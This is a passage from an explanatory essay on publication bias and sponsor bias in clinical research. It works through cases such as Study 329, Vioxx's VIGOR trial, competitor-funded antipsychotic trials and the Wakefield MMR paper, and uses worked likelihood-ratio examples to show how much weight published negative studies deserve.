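The finding on benefit is very solid, because the reanalysts' figures agree with those in the company's internal report. The 2001 article had misrepresented numbers the company already had. The finding on harm is less precise, because the team mainly checked the forms of patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, and it ran no statistical tests on harms. The team also acknowledged that some of its members had come together because they doubted the original article. It coded the adverse events without knowing who had taken which drug, to guard against bias.

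*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting paroxetine trials in children. GSK has also had to post the results of all its trials online, so *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could use a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents.

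Despite all this, the journal did not remove the article. It left the article unmarked until 30 September 2025, when it added an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a review is under way. A lawyer had sued three weeks earlier to force a retraction. Other papers had by then cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal had still not finished its review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared that April. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* describes another suit that the same lawyer has since filed, which seeks to make the publisher attach a corrective notice to the article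 before selling access to it.

### Oseltamivir

Governments around the world have stockpiled oseltamivir, the influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. For their Cochrane review of this class of drugs, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) searched trial registries and regulators' archives, wrote to the manufacturers, and asked for clinical study reports, rather than relying mainly on journal articles. These reports are the full accounts of trials that companies prepare for regulators, and they contain far more detail than journal articles.

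Access to the reports narrowed the dispute but didn't end it. A later summary, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to one day in otherwise healthy people. The Cochrane reviewers and researchers sponsored by Roche still disagree about how it does so. Access couldn't settle whether the drug helps in severe illness, the main reason to keep a stockpile, because there are no randomised trials that reviewers can pool. Observational studies suggest that the drug lowers the risk of death in severely ill patients, and the summary recommends keeping stockpiles on that basis.

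### What the rules require

Registration rules require researchers to register a trial publicly before it begins, so that others can notice if its results never appear. Results-reporting rules require them to post the findings, whether or not a journal publishes them. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it until the leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. Registrations then rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues' 2022 update. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for the trials it covered and provided for a public database of basic results. By 2010 the law covered adverse events and all drug and device trials from phase 2 onwards.

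In the update's list of newer antidepressant trials, all 22 with a registry number were published in some form, compared with only 2 of the 8 without one. Registration was only becoming normal in those years, so the age of the trials may explain part of the difference. Registration did not prevent misleading articles, since both of the desvenlafaxine trials published as a pooled success had registry numbers. Still, the pattern fits Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect was about zero in registered trials.

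Compliance with the rules on registering trials and reporting their results has been patchy. Turner and colleagues report that by early 2022 the American authorities had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines for unreported results. Many journals that officially supported registration were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Among trials approved in 2012, companies posted results far more often than independent investigators did.

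The rules also came too late for many drugs still in use, including the 12 older antidepressants, all of which the FDA had approved by 2004. For new research, Turner and colleagues favour a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

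### When nobody can get the data

In each of these cases, the correction depended on data from the companies. The FDA could demand the data by law, and IQWiG got them by publicly embarrassing Pfizer. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had to negotiate for access to the patient records. Most readers can do none of this, and they can't reliably infer the missing results from the published ones. Statisticians have devised many tests for selective reporting, but Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that none was known to reliably detect it or rule it out.

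One option is to withhold judgement, as IQWiG did at first with reboxetine. That makes sense for an institute that can wait and press the company for more data. But a doctor who has to prescribe something this week needs at least a rough estimate, which requires assumptions about the missing trials. The estimate can depend heavily on those assumptions, as it did in Oostrom's calculations.

Another option is to count each published negative trial more than once, to make up for the ones that never appeared. But the right multiplier is hard to guess. Among the older antidepressants, each of the 3 openly negative articles would have had to count as 12 trials to represent all 36. Among the newer ones, each of the 7 would have had to count as about 2 to represent all 15. Turner's team could calculate these multipliers only because it had the FDA's complete list.

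## How much weight a published negative study deserves

Most readers have no equivalent of the FDA's list, but they still have to decide how much a published negative study should change their minds. The best argument for giving it extra weight requires only the likelihood ratio and a guess about how often negative studies get published. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

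### When the number of studies is unknown

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the product works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that every positive study is published, but only one in ten negative studies is.

| Per 100 studies run | Product works | Product doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published | 80 | 10 |
| Negative, published | 2 | 9 |
| Negative, unpublished | 18 | 81 |
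| All published | 82 | 19 |

Someone who saw every study could compare the columns directly. A positive result is 80/10 = 8 times as probable if the product works, and a negative result is 90/20 = 4.5 times as probable if it doesn't.

A journal reader sees only the published studies, so the ratios should be calculated from those alone. If the product works, 80 of the 82 published studies are positive and 2 are negative. If it doesn't, 10 of the 19 are positive and 9 are negative. The ratio for a published positive is therefore (80/82) ÷ (10/19), or about 1.9 in favour of the product, down from 8. The ratio for a published negative is (9/19) ÷ (2/82), or about 19 against, up from 4.5. A reader who started at even odds would put the chance that the product works at 18% after taking one negative study at face value, and at 5% after this correction.

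If the product worked, nearly all published studies would be positive, so a negative one is more surprising than it would be in a complete set of studies, even though the study itself is no more accurate.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows too little about how many studies the company ran to learn anything from the number published. If a reader knows that companies usually run about five trials and finds only one paper, the four that seem to be missing are also evidence.

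### When a registry lists every study

Now suppose a registry lists all the studies. The chance that a given study is both negative and published is 2 in 100 if the product works and 9 in 100 if it doesn't. The ratio is again 4.5, because the one-in-ten publication rate for negative studies applies to both figures and cancels. The chance that a listed study is never published is 18 in 100 if the product works and 81 in 100 if it doesn't, also a ratio of 4.5. Each unpublished study therefore counts as much against the product as a published negative one.

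Take a reader who has found two papers on a product, one positive and one negative.

| What the reader knows about other studies | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| There are none | 1.8 in favour |
| One exists, unpublished | 2.5 against |
| Two exist, both unpublished | 11 against |
| Three exist, all unpublished | 51 against |
| Nothing | 10 against |

The same two papers can favour the product slightly or count heavily against it. For a reader who knows nothing about other studies, the correction has about the same effect as discovering two unpublished ones. If the registry shows no other studies, the correction is a mistake that turns mildly favourable evidence into strongly unfavourable evidence. If the registry shows three studies with unpublished results, a reader who counts them as negatives and also uses the corrected ratios of 1.9 and 19 will arrive at about 950 against the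 product, when the right figure is 51.

### What silence implies

Around 1980, Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and other economists developed a general argument for treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, explain how it works. Suppose firms have quality ratings from 1 to 5 and can prove them. Customers can't tell silent firms apart, so they treat them alike, and a firm with a 5 gains by showing its rating. Customers then know that silent firms have at most a 4, so firms with a 4 gain by showing theirs. This continues until only the firms with a 1 stay silent, and customers correctly assume the worst about them.

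The argument requires that firms can prove what they disclose, that disclosure costs little, and that customers know the firm has something to disclose and draw the right conclusion from its silence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. If a test shows that the product is poor, the seller can stay silent and let buyers suppose that the test was inconclusive. A registry makes this harder for a drug company because it shows that a trial took place, but the trial may still have stopped early for an ordinary reason.

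For silence to count heavily against a product, it also has to be rare among those with good results. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, mention evidence that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't display them. This was hardly a problem for the older antidepressants, since the FDA had judged only one of the 23 trials without an article positive. It could be a serious problem for universities, where investigators leave many results unreported whatever they found. If only half of positive studies and one in twenty negative studies appeared, the ratios for published studies would stay at 1.9 and 19, because negatives would still be a tenth as likely to appear as positives. But a silent study would count against the product by a factor of only 1.5 instead of 4.5.

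The argument also depends on the company being able to disclose all its studies. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, extend a model of Milgrom's in which the sender has many pieces of evidence but can show only a few, and so shows the best. If a company could show just one of ten studies, its silence about the other nine would reveal little about each. The study it showed would also be much weaker evidence. With the probabilities used above, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten studies of a useless product comes out positive, so a positive "best of ten" has a ratio of only about 1.5, and a positive "best of fifty" is practically no evidence at all.

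People are worse at this reasoning than the theory assumes. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it before another player guessed it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, while most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 worked because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, play reached the theoretical prediction only when participants switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Farina and colleagues found that people became more sceptical when the sender had more evidence to choose from, but not sceptical enough.

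If readers were fully sceptical, some of the burden would fall on honest companies. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a sender whose amount of research is hidden. The sender does more research than he would if others could observe the amount, and then discloses all of it, because readers would otherwise suspect him of holding something back. Registering a single trial doesn't fully solve this if the company can run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that a public commitment to one experiment can lose some of its value to the sender when the audience is sufficiently unsure how many more the sender could run.

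### Correcting a whole literature

Statisticians make a similar correction with selection models. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016) describe two parts of these models in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*. One part describes the results that would be seen if every study were published, and the other describes how the chance of publication depends on the result. Larry Hedges proposed the first such model in 1984, assuming that only significant results are published. Later versions estimate how likely non-significant results are to be published. In *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, Hedges (1992) used a step function, in which the chance of publication jumps at chosen levels of significance.

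Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the general formula behind the illustration. For a given true effect,

chance of a result among published studies = chance of that result among all studies × (its chance of publication ÷ the average chance of publication).

If the product works, the chance that a published study is negative is still 0.2 × (0.1/0.82), or 2.4%. Halving the publication rate for every kind of result doesn't change this chance, because only the relative rates matter here.

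A reviewer can also use the same rates to correct an average. Weighting each study by 1 divided by its chance of publication restores the original mix of results. In the earlier example of a back-pain drug with a true benefit of 3 points, 32 in 100 trials are significant, with an average benefit of 5.2 points, and the other 68 average about 1.9. If all the significant trials and a tenth of the others are published, the published average is about 4.7 points. Counting each published non-significant trial ten times brings the average back to 3.

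One published negative study is less informative than ten, even though a weight of ten is right for the average. In the earlier illustration, ten independent negative studies would have a combined ratio of 4.5 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 million, against the product. One published negative study has a ratio of 19, because the reader has only inferred that other negative studies probably exist.

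Andrews and Kasy also correct the confidence intervals of individual studies, which shows more directly how much extra weight a negative study deserves. The public agency's trial of 100 patients found a benefit of 1 point, with an interval from −7 to 9. If non-significant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, their method narrows the interval to roughly −5 to 6, about as narrow as the ordinary interval from a trial of 200 patients. A reader who has no idea how many trials exist would then be roughly right to double the agency trial's weight. The interval still includes a benefit of 5 points, so the trial remains inconclusive.

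### How uncertain the publication rate is

All of this depends on a rate that readers seldom know. Andrews and Kasy estimate it in two ways. The first uses systematic replications. If publication didn't depend on results, a significant original study followed by a nonsignificant replication of the same size should be as common as the reverse, so any imbalance reveals selection. The second compares small studies with large ones, assuming that they measure similar true effects.

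Their estimates vary widely between fields. The table applies four of these rates to the invented product, along with rates of 10% and 100% for comparison.

| Chance that a negative study appears, relative to a positive one | Published positive, ratio in favour | Published negative, ratio against |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (economics experiments) | 1.3 | 29 |
| 10% (the illustration) | 1.9 | 19 |
| 25% (deworming trials, second method) | 3.1 | 12 |
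| 30% (minimum-wage studies) | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100% (no selection) | 8 | 4.5 |
| 250% (deworming trials, main method) | 14 | 2.5 |

The deworming figures come from trials of whether mass treatment for worms makes children heavier. Andrews and Kasy estimate with their main method that non-significant results were 2.5 times as likely as significant ones to enter the review they studied, and with an alternative method that they were a quarter as likely. The 22 estimates from 20 studies are too few to settle which figure is closer to the truth. Depending on the method, a reader would give published negatives more or less weight than their face value.

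McShane and colleagues recommend using selection models mainly to see how much the answer changes under different assumptions, and they warn against treating any single corrected estimate as the truth. In the illustration, though, the ratio for a published negative study couldn't exceed 36, the product of the two face-value ratios, 8 and 4.5, even if negative studies were almost never published.

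### The antidepressant trials

Of the 36 older antidepressant trials that the FDA did not judge positive, 3, or one in twelve, were published as not positive. That is close to the rate in the illustration, but the trials were less informative. Turner and colleagues report a median size of about 148 patients. With two equal groups, a trial of that size would detect the drugs' average effect of 0.31 standard deviations only about 47% of the time, which fits the FDA's judgment that about half of the trials were positive.

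A non-significant result from such a trial is about 95/53 = 1.8 times as probable if the drug does nothing as if it has the average effect. A publication rate of one in twelve raises that ratio to about 7 for a reader who doesn't know how many trials exist. The ratio stays at 1.8 for a reader with the FDA's list, who can count the unpublished trials separately. The trials on the full list showed that the drugs worked, so a reader who found one of the three openly negative articles and gave it the larger weight could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the drug it tested.

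Weighting also can't correct for the 11 trials that journals presented as positive against the FDA's verdict. If each of the 3 openly negative articles counts twelve times, the 11 misreported trials count twice, once as negatives through the weights and once as positives in the literature. The weighted total is 84 trials, 57% of them apparently positive, whereas the FDA had 74 trials and judged 51% positive. Using weights to replace only the unpublished trials avoids the double counting but raises the apparently positive share to 66%, because the misreported trials then count only as positives.

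Apparent positives deserve less trust when some negative studies are presented as positive. If 11 in 36 of the invented product's negative studies appeared as positive, a useless product would produce apparent positives 37.5% of the time instead of 10%. Even with a complete registry, the ratio for an apparent positive would drop from 8 to 2.3, while the ratio for an openly negative study would remain 4.5.

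Selection models have the same problem, because they usually treat the published number as the study's real result. Andrews and Kasy's basic model can account for researchers running many independent analyses and submitting only the significant ones. A more general version covers almost any manipulation, but it relies on systematic replications. Without those, someone has to compare the article with the protocol or the regulator's file, as Turner's team did with the two desvenlafaxine trials.

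### Studies that could hardly have succeeded

The strongest objection to a blanket rule is that some trials have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. The null result from the agency's small back-pain trial has a ratio of only 1.25 against a true benefit of 5 points. With a publication rate of one in ten and an unknown number of trials, the ratio rises to about 2.7, which is still weaker evidence than a single negative study of the invented product taken at face value. A reader who applied the ratio of 19 to every negative paper would overstate this trial's evidence sevenfold.

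Some trials can't distinguish good drugs from bad ones. Patients on placebo may improve so much, or raters may score so inconsistently, that no drug beats placebo. A third group on an established drug can reveal this problem. If the established drug also fails, the new drug was about as likely to fail whether or not it works, so the ratio is close to 1. Publication bias can't strengthen such a result. If good and bad drugs are equally likely to produce a positive result, their trials are also equally likely to be published, so the correction factor is 1.

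In the list that Turner and colleagues compiled, seven of the 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants included a group on an established drug. A reader with the full results could check whether that drug had worked. But journals published only two of the seven openly as negative trials. Three never appeared in a journal, and the other two were the desvenlafaxine trials, which appeared as a single success. The reboxetine trials in which an SSRI beat placebo passed this check, and they deserve much more weight than a small null study because of their design.

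### Negative results that attract attention

The premise that negative studies are harder to publish can also be false. A trial that finds a famous drug useless is newsworthy. Andrews and Kasy note that journals might publish one-off replications only when they "debunk" earlier results. In a simple model of journal policy, they also find that journals serve readers best by publishing the results that would change beliefs most. For a trusted treatment, those would often be negative results. If negative studies of the invented product were twice as likely to appear as positive ones, a published negative would have a ratio of only 2.8 against the product, below its face value of 4.5, and a published positive would have a ratio of nearly 13 in its favour.

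The rate may also depend on who ran the study. Oostrom found that good results made a study more likely to be published mainly when the drug's maker was involved. If that holds more widely, publication bias justifies giving extra weight to negative studies from the company itself, but hardly any extra weight to those from independent teams. People who distrust industry tend to give the extra weight to the independent studies instead.

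### Correcting only once

The argument supports giving a published negative study extra weight when the study could have detected the benefit and the reader doesn't know how many studies of the product exist but has good reason to think that negative ones are published less often. If a complete registry exists, the reader should instead count the registered studies that never reported results, and give the published negative study no extra weight. If the registry is partial, the right weight is somewhere in between, since some studies may be unlisted.

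Reviewers can easily correct for missing trials twice by accident. Oostrom's estimate that sponsorship adds 0.17 standard deviations already includes the effect of missing trials, so this happens when reviewers subtract it from company trials and then count published negatives several times to represent the missing ones. It also happens when they add extra weight to a pooled estimate that already comes from a selection model or from the FDA's files.

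A reader can make the same mistake when choosing the starting odds. Suppose that 1,000 companies each test one product once, and that 200 of the products work. With the probabilities used above, journals will publish negative studies of 4 products that work and 72 that don't, so the odds after a published negative are 18 to 1 against. A reader can reach that figure by multiplying the odds among all products, 4 to 1 against, by 4.5, or by starting with the products that have a published study, of which 164 work and 152 don't, and applying the ratio of 19. Combining the odds among all products with the ratio of 19 gives 78 to 1, which is far too pessimistic.

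Andrews and Kasy prove that, in general, selection leaves a reader's conclusion unchanged if every study measures its own unrelated effect, but changes it if all the studies measure the same effect. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, traces the puzzle to the statistician Philip Dawid and finds it disturbing how much the answer depends on the prior assumptions. In a later post, *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), he points out that results for one treatment can't inform us about another in the way that repeated samples of the same treatment can inform us about each other. Drug companies usually run several trials of each drug, so the number of trials matters, and a reader should look for it in the registry before adjusting the weight of any one paper.

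## Findings against the sponsor's interest, and studies paid for by rivals

Publication bias gives a negative study extra weight because other studies were never published. Who paid for the study can be a separate reason to give it more weight. A finding against interest is a result that harms the party that paid for it or published it, such as a drug company's report that its own pill failed. Such a result is more believable because the company had a strong motive to avoid it and some power to do so.

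Suppose an independent study of a product comes out negative 30% of the time if the product works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. A negative result then counts 90/30 = 3 to 1 against the product. The maker tilts its own studies towards positive results, so they come out negative only 10% of the time if the product works and 70% of the time if it doesn't. A negative result from the maker therefore counts 70/10 = 7 to 1 against. A reader who started at even odds would put the chance that the product doesn't work at 75% after a negative independent study and at 88% after a negative study from the maker.

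The same tilt weakens the maker's positive results. A positive result from an independent study favours the product by 70/10 = 7 to 1, but one from the maker favours it by only 90/30 = 3 to 1. To be consistent, anyone who gives extra weight to a company's negative results must also discount its positive ones.

How much extra weight a sponsor's negative result deserves depends on how the sponsor biases its studies. If the maker inflates every result by a similar amount, it will turn many failed studies of good products into successes, because those tend to fail narrowly, but few failed studies of useless ones. In the back-pain trial with 400 patients, if the drug truly helps by 5 points, an unbiased trial fails 29% of the time, and inflating the result by 2 points cuts that to 6%. If the drug does nothing, the same inflation only cuts the failure rate from 97.5% to 83%. With the inflation,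 a failed trial is therefore about 13 times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it helps by 5 points, up from about 3 times without it.

A company that can turn any failure into a success, however bad, earns no such credit. If the maker in the first example rewrote two-thirds of its negative reports as positive, the negative rates would fall from 30% and 90% to 10% and 30%, and the ratio would stay at 3. If the company hides its failures instead, the tilt in its published results is publication bias, and a reader who has already corrected for that should not correct again.

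### The rule in court

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which covers most out-of-court statements offered as proof. One exception resembles the argument about sponsors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* sets out the exception's 2010 wording. If the speaker can't testify, a court may hear a statement that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" because it was so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position.

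The legal rule on statements against interest only makes a statement admissible, and the jury still decides how much weight it deserves. The rule also concerns the speaker's sincerity, and a sincere speaker can be wrong. A company that reports a failed trial of its own drug probably isn't lying, but the trial may have been too small to detect the drug's benefit.

The Supreme Court reads the exception narrowly. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), reproduced on FindLaw, a man caught with cocaine in his car had told an investigator that it belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker. Those remarks don't make the rest of the story more credible, because mixing damaging truths with convenient falsehoods is an effective way to lie. Research papers should be read the same way, since a paper can contain both a result that hurts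 the sponsor and an explanation of it that suits the sponsor.

### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results of VIGOR, Merck's trial of its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) against naproxen. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either Vioxx, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. Over a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had about half the rate of ulcers, bleeding and other serious stomach events. But 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of patients on naproxen.

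Merck wanted the stomach result, but the heart attacks were a finding against its interest, about a drug that came to earn the company more than $2.5 billion a year. Readers had good reason to take the count seriously. Independent committees assessed the cardiovascular events without knowing which patients had taken which drug, and the trial excluded patients who needed aspirin to protect their hearts, which probably kept the number down.

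The paper comparing Vioxx with naproxen made the heart risk of Vioxx hard to see. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) points out that it gave the stomach risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. It reported that heart attacks were less common on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, instead of about five times as common on Vioxx. The paper then suggested that naproxen protects the heart by stopping platelets from clumping, so that Vioxx only looked dangerous by comparison. Shari Targum, an FDA reviewer, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this.

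The count was also incomplete. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. At least two of the authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The full count was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, which raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. The omission mattered more for the paper's claim that the difference was not significant among patients who did not need aspirin. Their relative risk was 2.25 without the three heart attacks and 3.0 with them. Neither figure was statistically significant, but the second had a confidence interval of 0.91 to 12.78, which gives little reassurance.

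A reader who applied the reasoning in *Williamson* would have accepted the reported heart attacks, treated the 0.4% rate on Vioxx as a minimum, and given no credit to the explanation that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, which suited Merck. That explanation is also inconsistent with the data. For naproxen alone to produce a fivefold difference, it would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled observational studies of naproxen and estimated a reduction of 14%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 25%. Even a 25% reduction would make a harmless drug look only 1.33 times as risky as naproxen, which is below the lower limit of 1.68 in VIGOR's confidence interval for the full count of heart attacks.

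The same analysis pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx. By the end of 2000 they included 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk on Vioxx was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). That risk didn't clearly depend on whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo, although there were too few heart attacks to rule out a difference.

Merck may have been sincere. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that the company "really believed" at the time that naproxen was protective. But a reader still has to test a self-serving explanation, even if the company believes it. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Merck’s Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001), Merck issued a press release in May 2001 about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", a description the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September.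 The FDA had the trial's findings in June 2000, but the drug's label didn't change until April 2002, according to a Senate hearing record on GovInfo.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented colon polyps found more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events on the drug than on placebo. The comparison was with placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could no longer explain the difference.

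### When a rival pays

People who distrust company research sometimes look to studies funded by competitors to correct it. *Relationship between drug company funding and outcomes of clinical psychiatric research* (Kelly, Cohen and colleagues, 2006) compared the results of competitor-funded studies with those of other studies. It collected 542 drug outcomes from abstracts in the 1992 and 2002 issues of four psychiatric journals. Raters who didn't know who had funded each study judged whether each outcome favoured the drug.

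| Who paid | Outcomes that favoured the drug |
|---|---|
| The drug's maker | 78% |
| No industry sponsor | 48% |
| A competitor | 28% |

The pattern held after adjustment for drug, diagnosis, sample size and some features of study design. The competitors' figure is 28%, but it should be close to 48% if they were neutral. The makers' figure is 78%.

Some of the 20 points may have a cause other than bias. A competitor usually tests a drug against its own product, which is harder to beat than a placebo, and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for this. The raters also saw only abstracts, so the percentages depend partly on how authors described their results.

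Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly avoid the first problem, because both companies' trials compare the same two drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected such trials of the newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. Two physicians judged which drug each abstract favoured, after the drug names had been replaced with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses removed. They found that 27 of 30 abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

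Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?* reports that Eli Lilly's Zyprexa (olanzapine) beat Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone) in all five trials that Lilly funded, while Risperdal won three of the four that Janssen funded. If funding made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Oostrom also found a larger sponsorship effect when she compared only industry-funded trials. The most likely explanation is that the two drugs differed less than the trials did. The Janssen trial that Risperdal didn't win is a finding against the sponsor's interest, and it probably deserves more weight than any one of Lilly's five wins if its methods were as good.

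Heres and colleagues looked for design choices that could have biased the results, and doses stood out. Research from the mid-1990s found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders with no extra benefit. Two of the maker's own trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used more, and several allowed up to 12 mg. Trials that capped olanzapine at 15 mg similarly put it at a disadvantage, because its most effective dose was 20 mg. Some trials also set such a loose test of equivalence that a drug could count as no worse than its rival with just over 60% of the rival's effect.

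Heres and colleagues stress that none of this proves the doses decided the results. They also found that industry trials often had better methods than the independent ones. The independent trials had between 9 and 113 patients per group and were often too small to detect a difference. One remedy they suggest is that a company planning a trial could ask its competitor to propose the dose of the competitor's drug.

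### When opposed interests produce the truth

Adversarial trials rest on the idea that two opposed parties will bring out the facts between them. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is true. In their model, the parties can prove what they know and may stay silent, but they can't lie. The maker of a good drug proves that it is good, and a rival proves it when the drug is bad, so the buyer only has to believe what someone has proved. Gentzkow and Kamenica stated the general condition, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

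This requires much less of the reader than the argument about silent firms, which works only if customers assume the worst about any firm that says nothing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the reader's need for scepticism and background knowledge. When the parties' interests are less opposed, an unsophisticated or poorly informed reader can still reach the wrong conclusion.

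The argument applies to research only if both sides can study the question, both publish what they find, and someone can check it. The last condition is hard to meet. Vaccari (2023) notes that readers can rely on interested parties when misreporting is prohibitively burdensome, but that in many situations the burden is manageable. In the antipsychotic trials, each company could favor its own drug without misreporting anything, by choosing doses that suited it. Someone who read only the abstracts couldn't tell which doses were fair, though a specialist with the full papers often could.

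The Vioxx lawsuits show that opponents can uncover omissions in a sponsor's study when they have the power to check it. People suing Merck subpoenaed a memorandum showing that VIGOR's authors knew about three heart attacks missing from the paper. The journal's editors had known about the heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but until they saw the memorandum they believed the authors had learned of them too late to include them.

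### Where rivalry fails

Rivals often share an interest in the whole class of products they sell, whether they are makers of similar painkillers or AI companies that test one another's models. Vioxx's main competitor was Pfizer's Celebrex, which also blocks the enzyme COX-2. Proof that blocking COX-2 harms the heart would have hurt both companies. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that a researcher named FitzGerald, whose work had raised the possibility, urged Merck and a rival firm to investigate, and that both turned him away. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, recounts that in December 2004, less than three months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer announced that it was ending a polyp trial of Celebrex because the trial also showed more cardiovascular events. Neither company had wanted that fact known, so their rivalry did not work as a check.

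A cheap alternative may have no sponsor with the money or motive to champion it. The makers of new antipsychotics tested their drugs against one another, but no company had much to gain from showing that perphenazine, an old generic, was just as good. The American government eventually paid for that comparison, which followed patients for 18 months and cost $44 million (CNN Money, 2005). Patients did not stop taking perphenazine significantly sooner than they stopped taking any of the four newer drugs in the first comparison. This null result came from what the head of the funding agency called the largest independent trial of existing schizophrenia treatments. Trials of Zyprexa against Risperdal could not have shown whether either was worth paying more for than perphenazine.

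Even when rivals test each other's claims, their biases may not cancel in a pooled average, because one firm may have far more to spend on trials. Suppose a maker's trials overstate a drug's benefit by 2 points and a rival's understate it by 2. If the two firms enrol equal numbers of patients, the errors cancel. If the maker enrols four times as many as the rival, the pooled average is too high by (4 × 2 − 1 × 2) ÷ 5 = 1.2 points.

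### The MMR study

In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of the children linked the onset to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper said it had not proved a connection, but Wakefield told reporters he favoured separate vaccines. Vaccination rates in Britain then fell for several years.

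The finding was very unwelcome to the vaccine's makers, so anyone who trusts research because it goes against industry would have given it extra weight. But in 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had been working for lawyers who were preparing a claim against those makers, and that some of the children were involved in the claim. Public legal-aid money, paid through the lawyers, had funded research, and Deer later reported that Wakefield's own fees came to more than £400,000. The paper disclosed none of this. Although its result harmed industry, it was not a finding against interest, because it served the side that was paying Wakefield.

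The paper's design alone was reason not to give it much weight as evidence about autism. It had no comparison group, and British children received the vaccine at around the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism. Because about nine in ten toddlers were vaccinated, many parents of autistic children would remember a recent injection whether or not it had any effect. So reports from eight such families are almost as likely if the vaccine is harmless as if it isn't.

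But checking the design would not have exposed the false details. In 2010 Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. Deer compared the paper with the children's records and found misreported or altered facts in all twelve cases. If editors had known about the lawyers in 1998, they would have had a reason to ask for those records. Far better evidence has since resolved the scientific question. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common in those who had the vaccine (hazard ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

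A critic who has worked for litigants can still be right. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues had worked on the litigation against Merck at the plaintiffs' request when they wrote *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). Their account sounded like a plaintiff lawyer's opening statement, according to a published reply. But they disclosed the work, and readers didn't have to trust them to accept the case against Vioxx, because the heart attacks were recorded in Merck's own trial and the FDA's files.

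### What weight a rival's study warrants

A rival that pays for a study has its own interest in the result, opposite to the maker's. In the example at the start of this section, the maker's figures are what one would get if results followed a bell curve and the maker shifted every result upward by a fixed amount. The last row of the table extends the example by assuming that a rival shifts results downward by the same amount.

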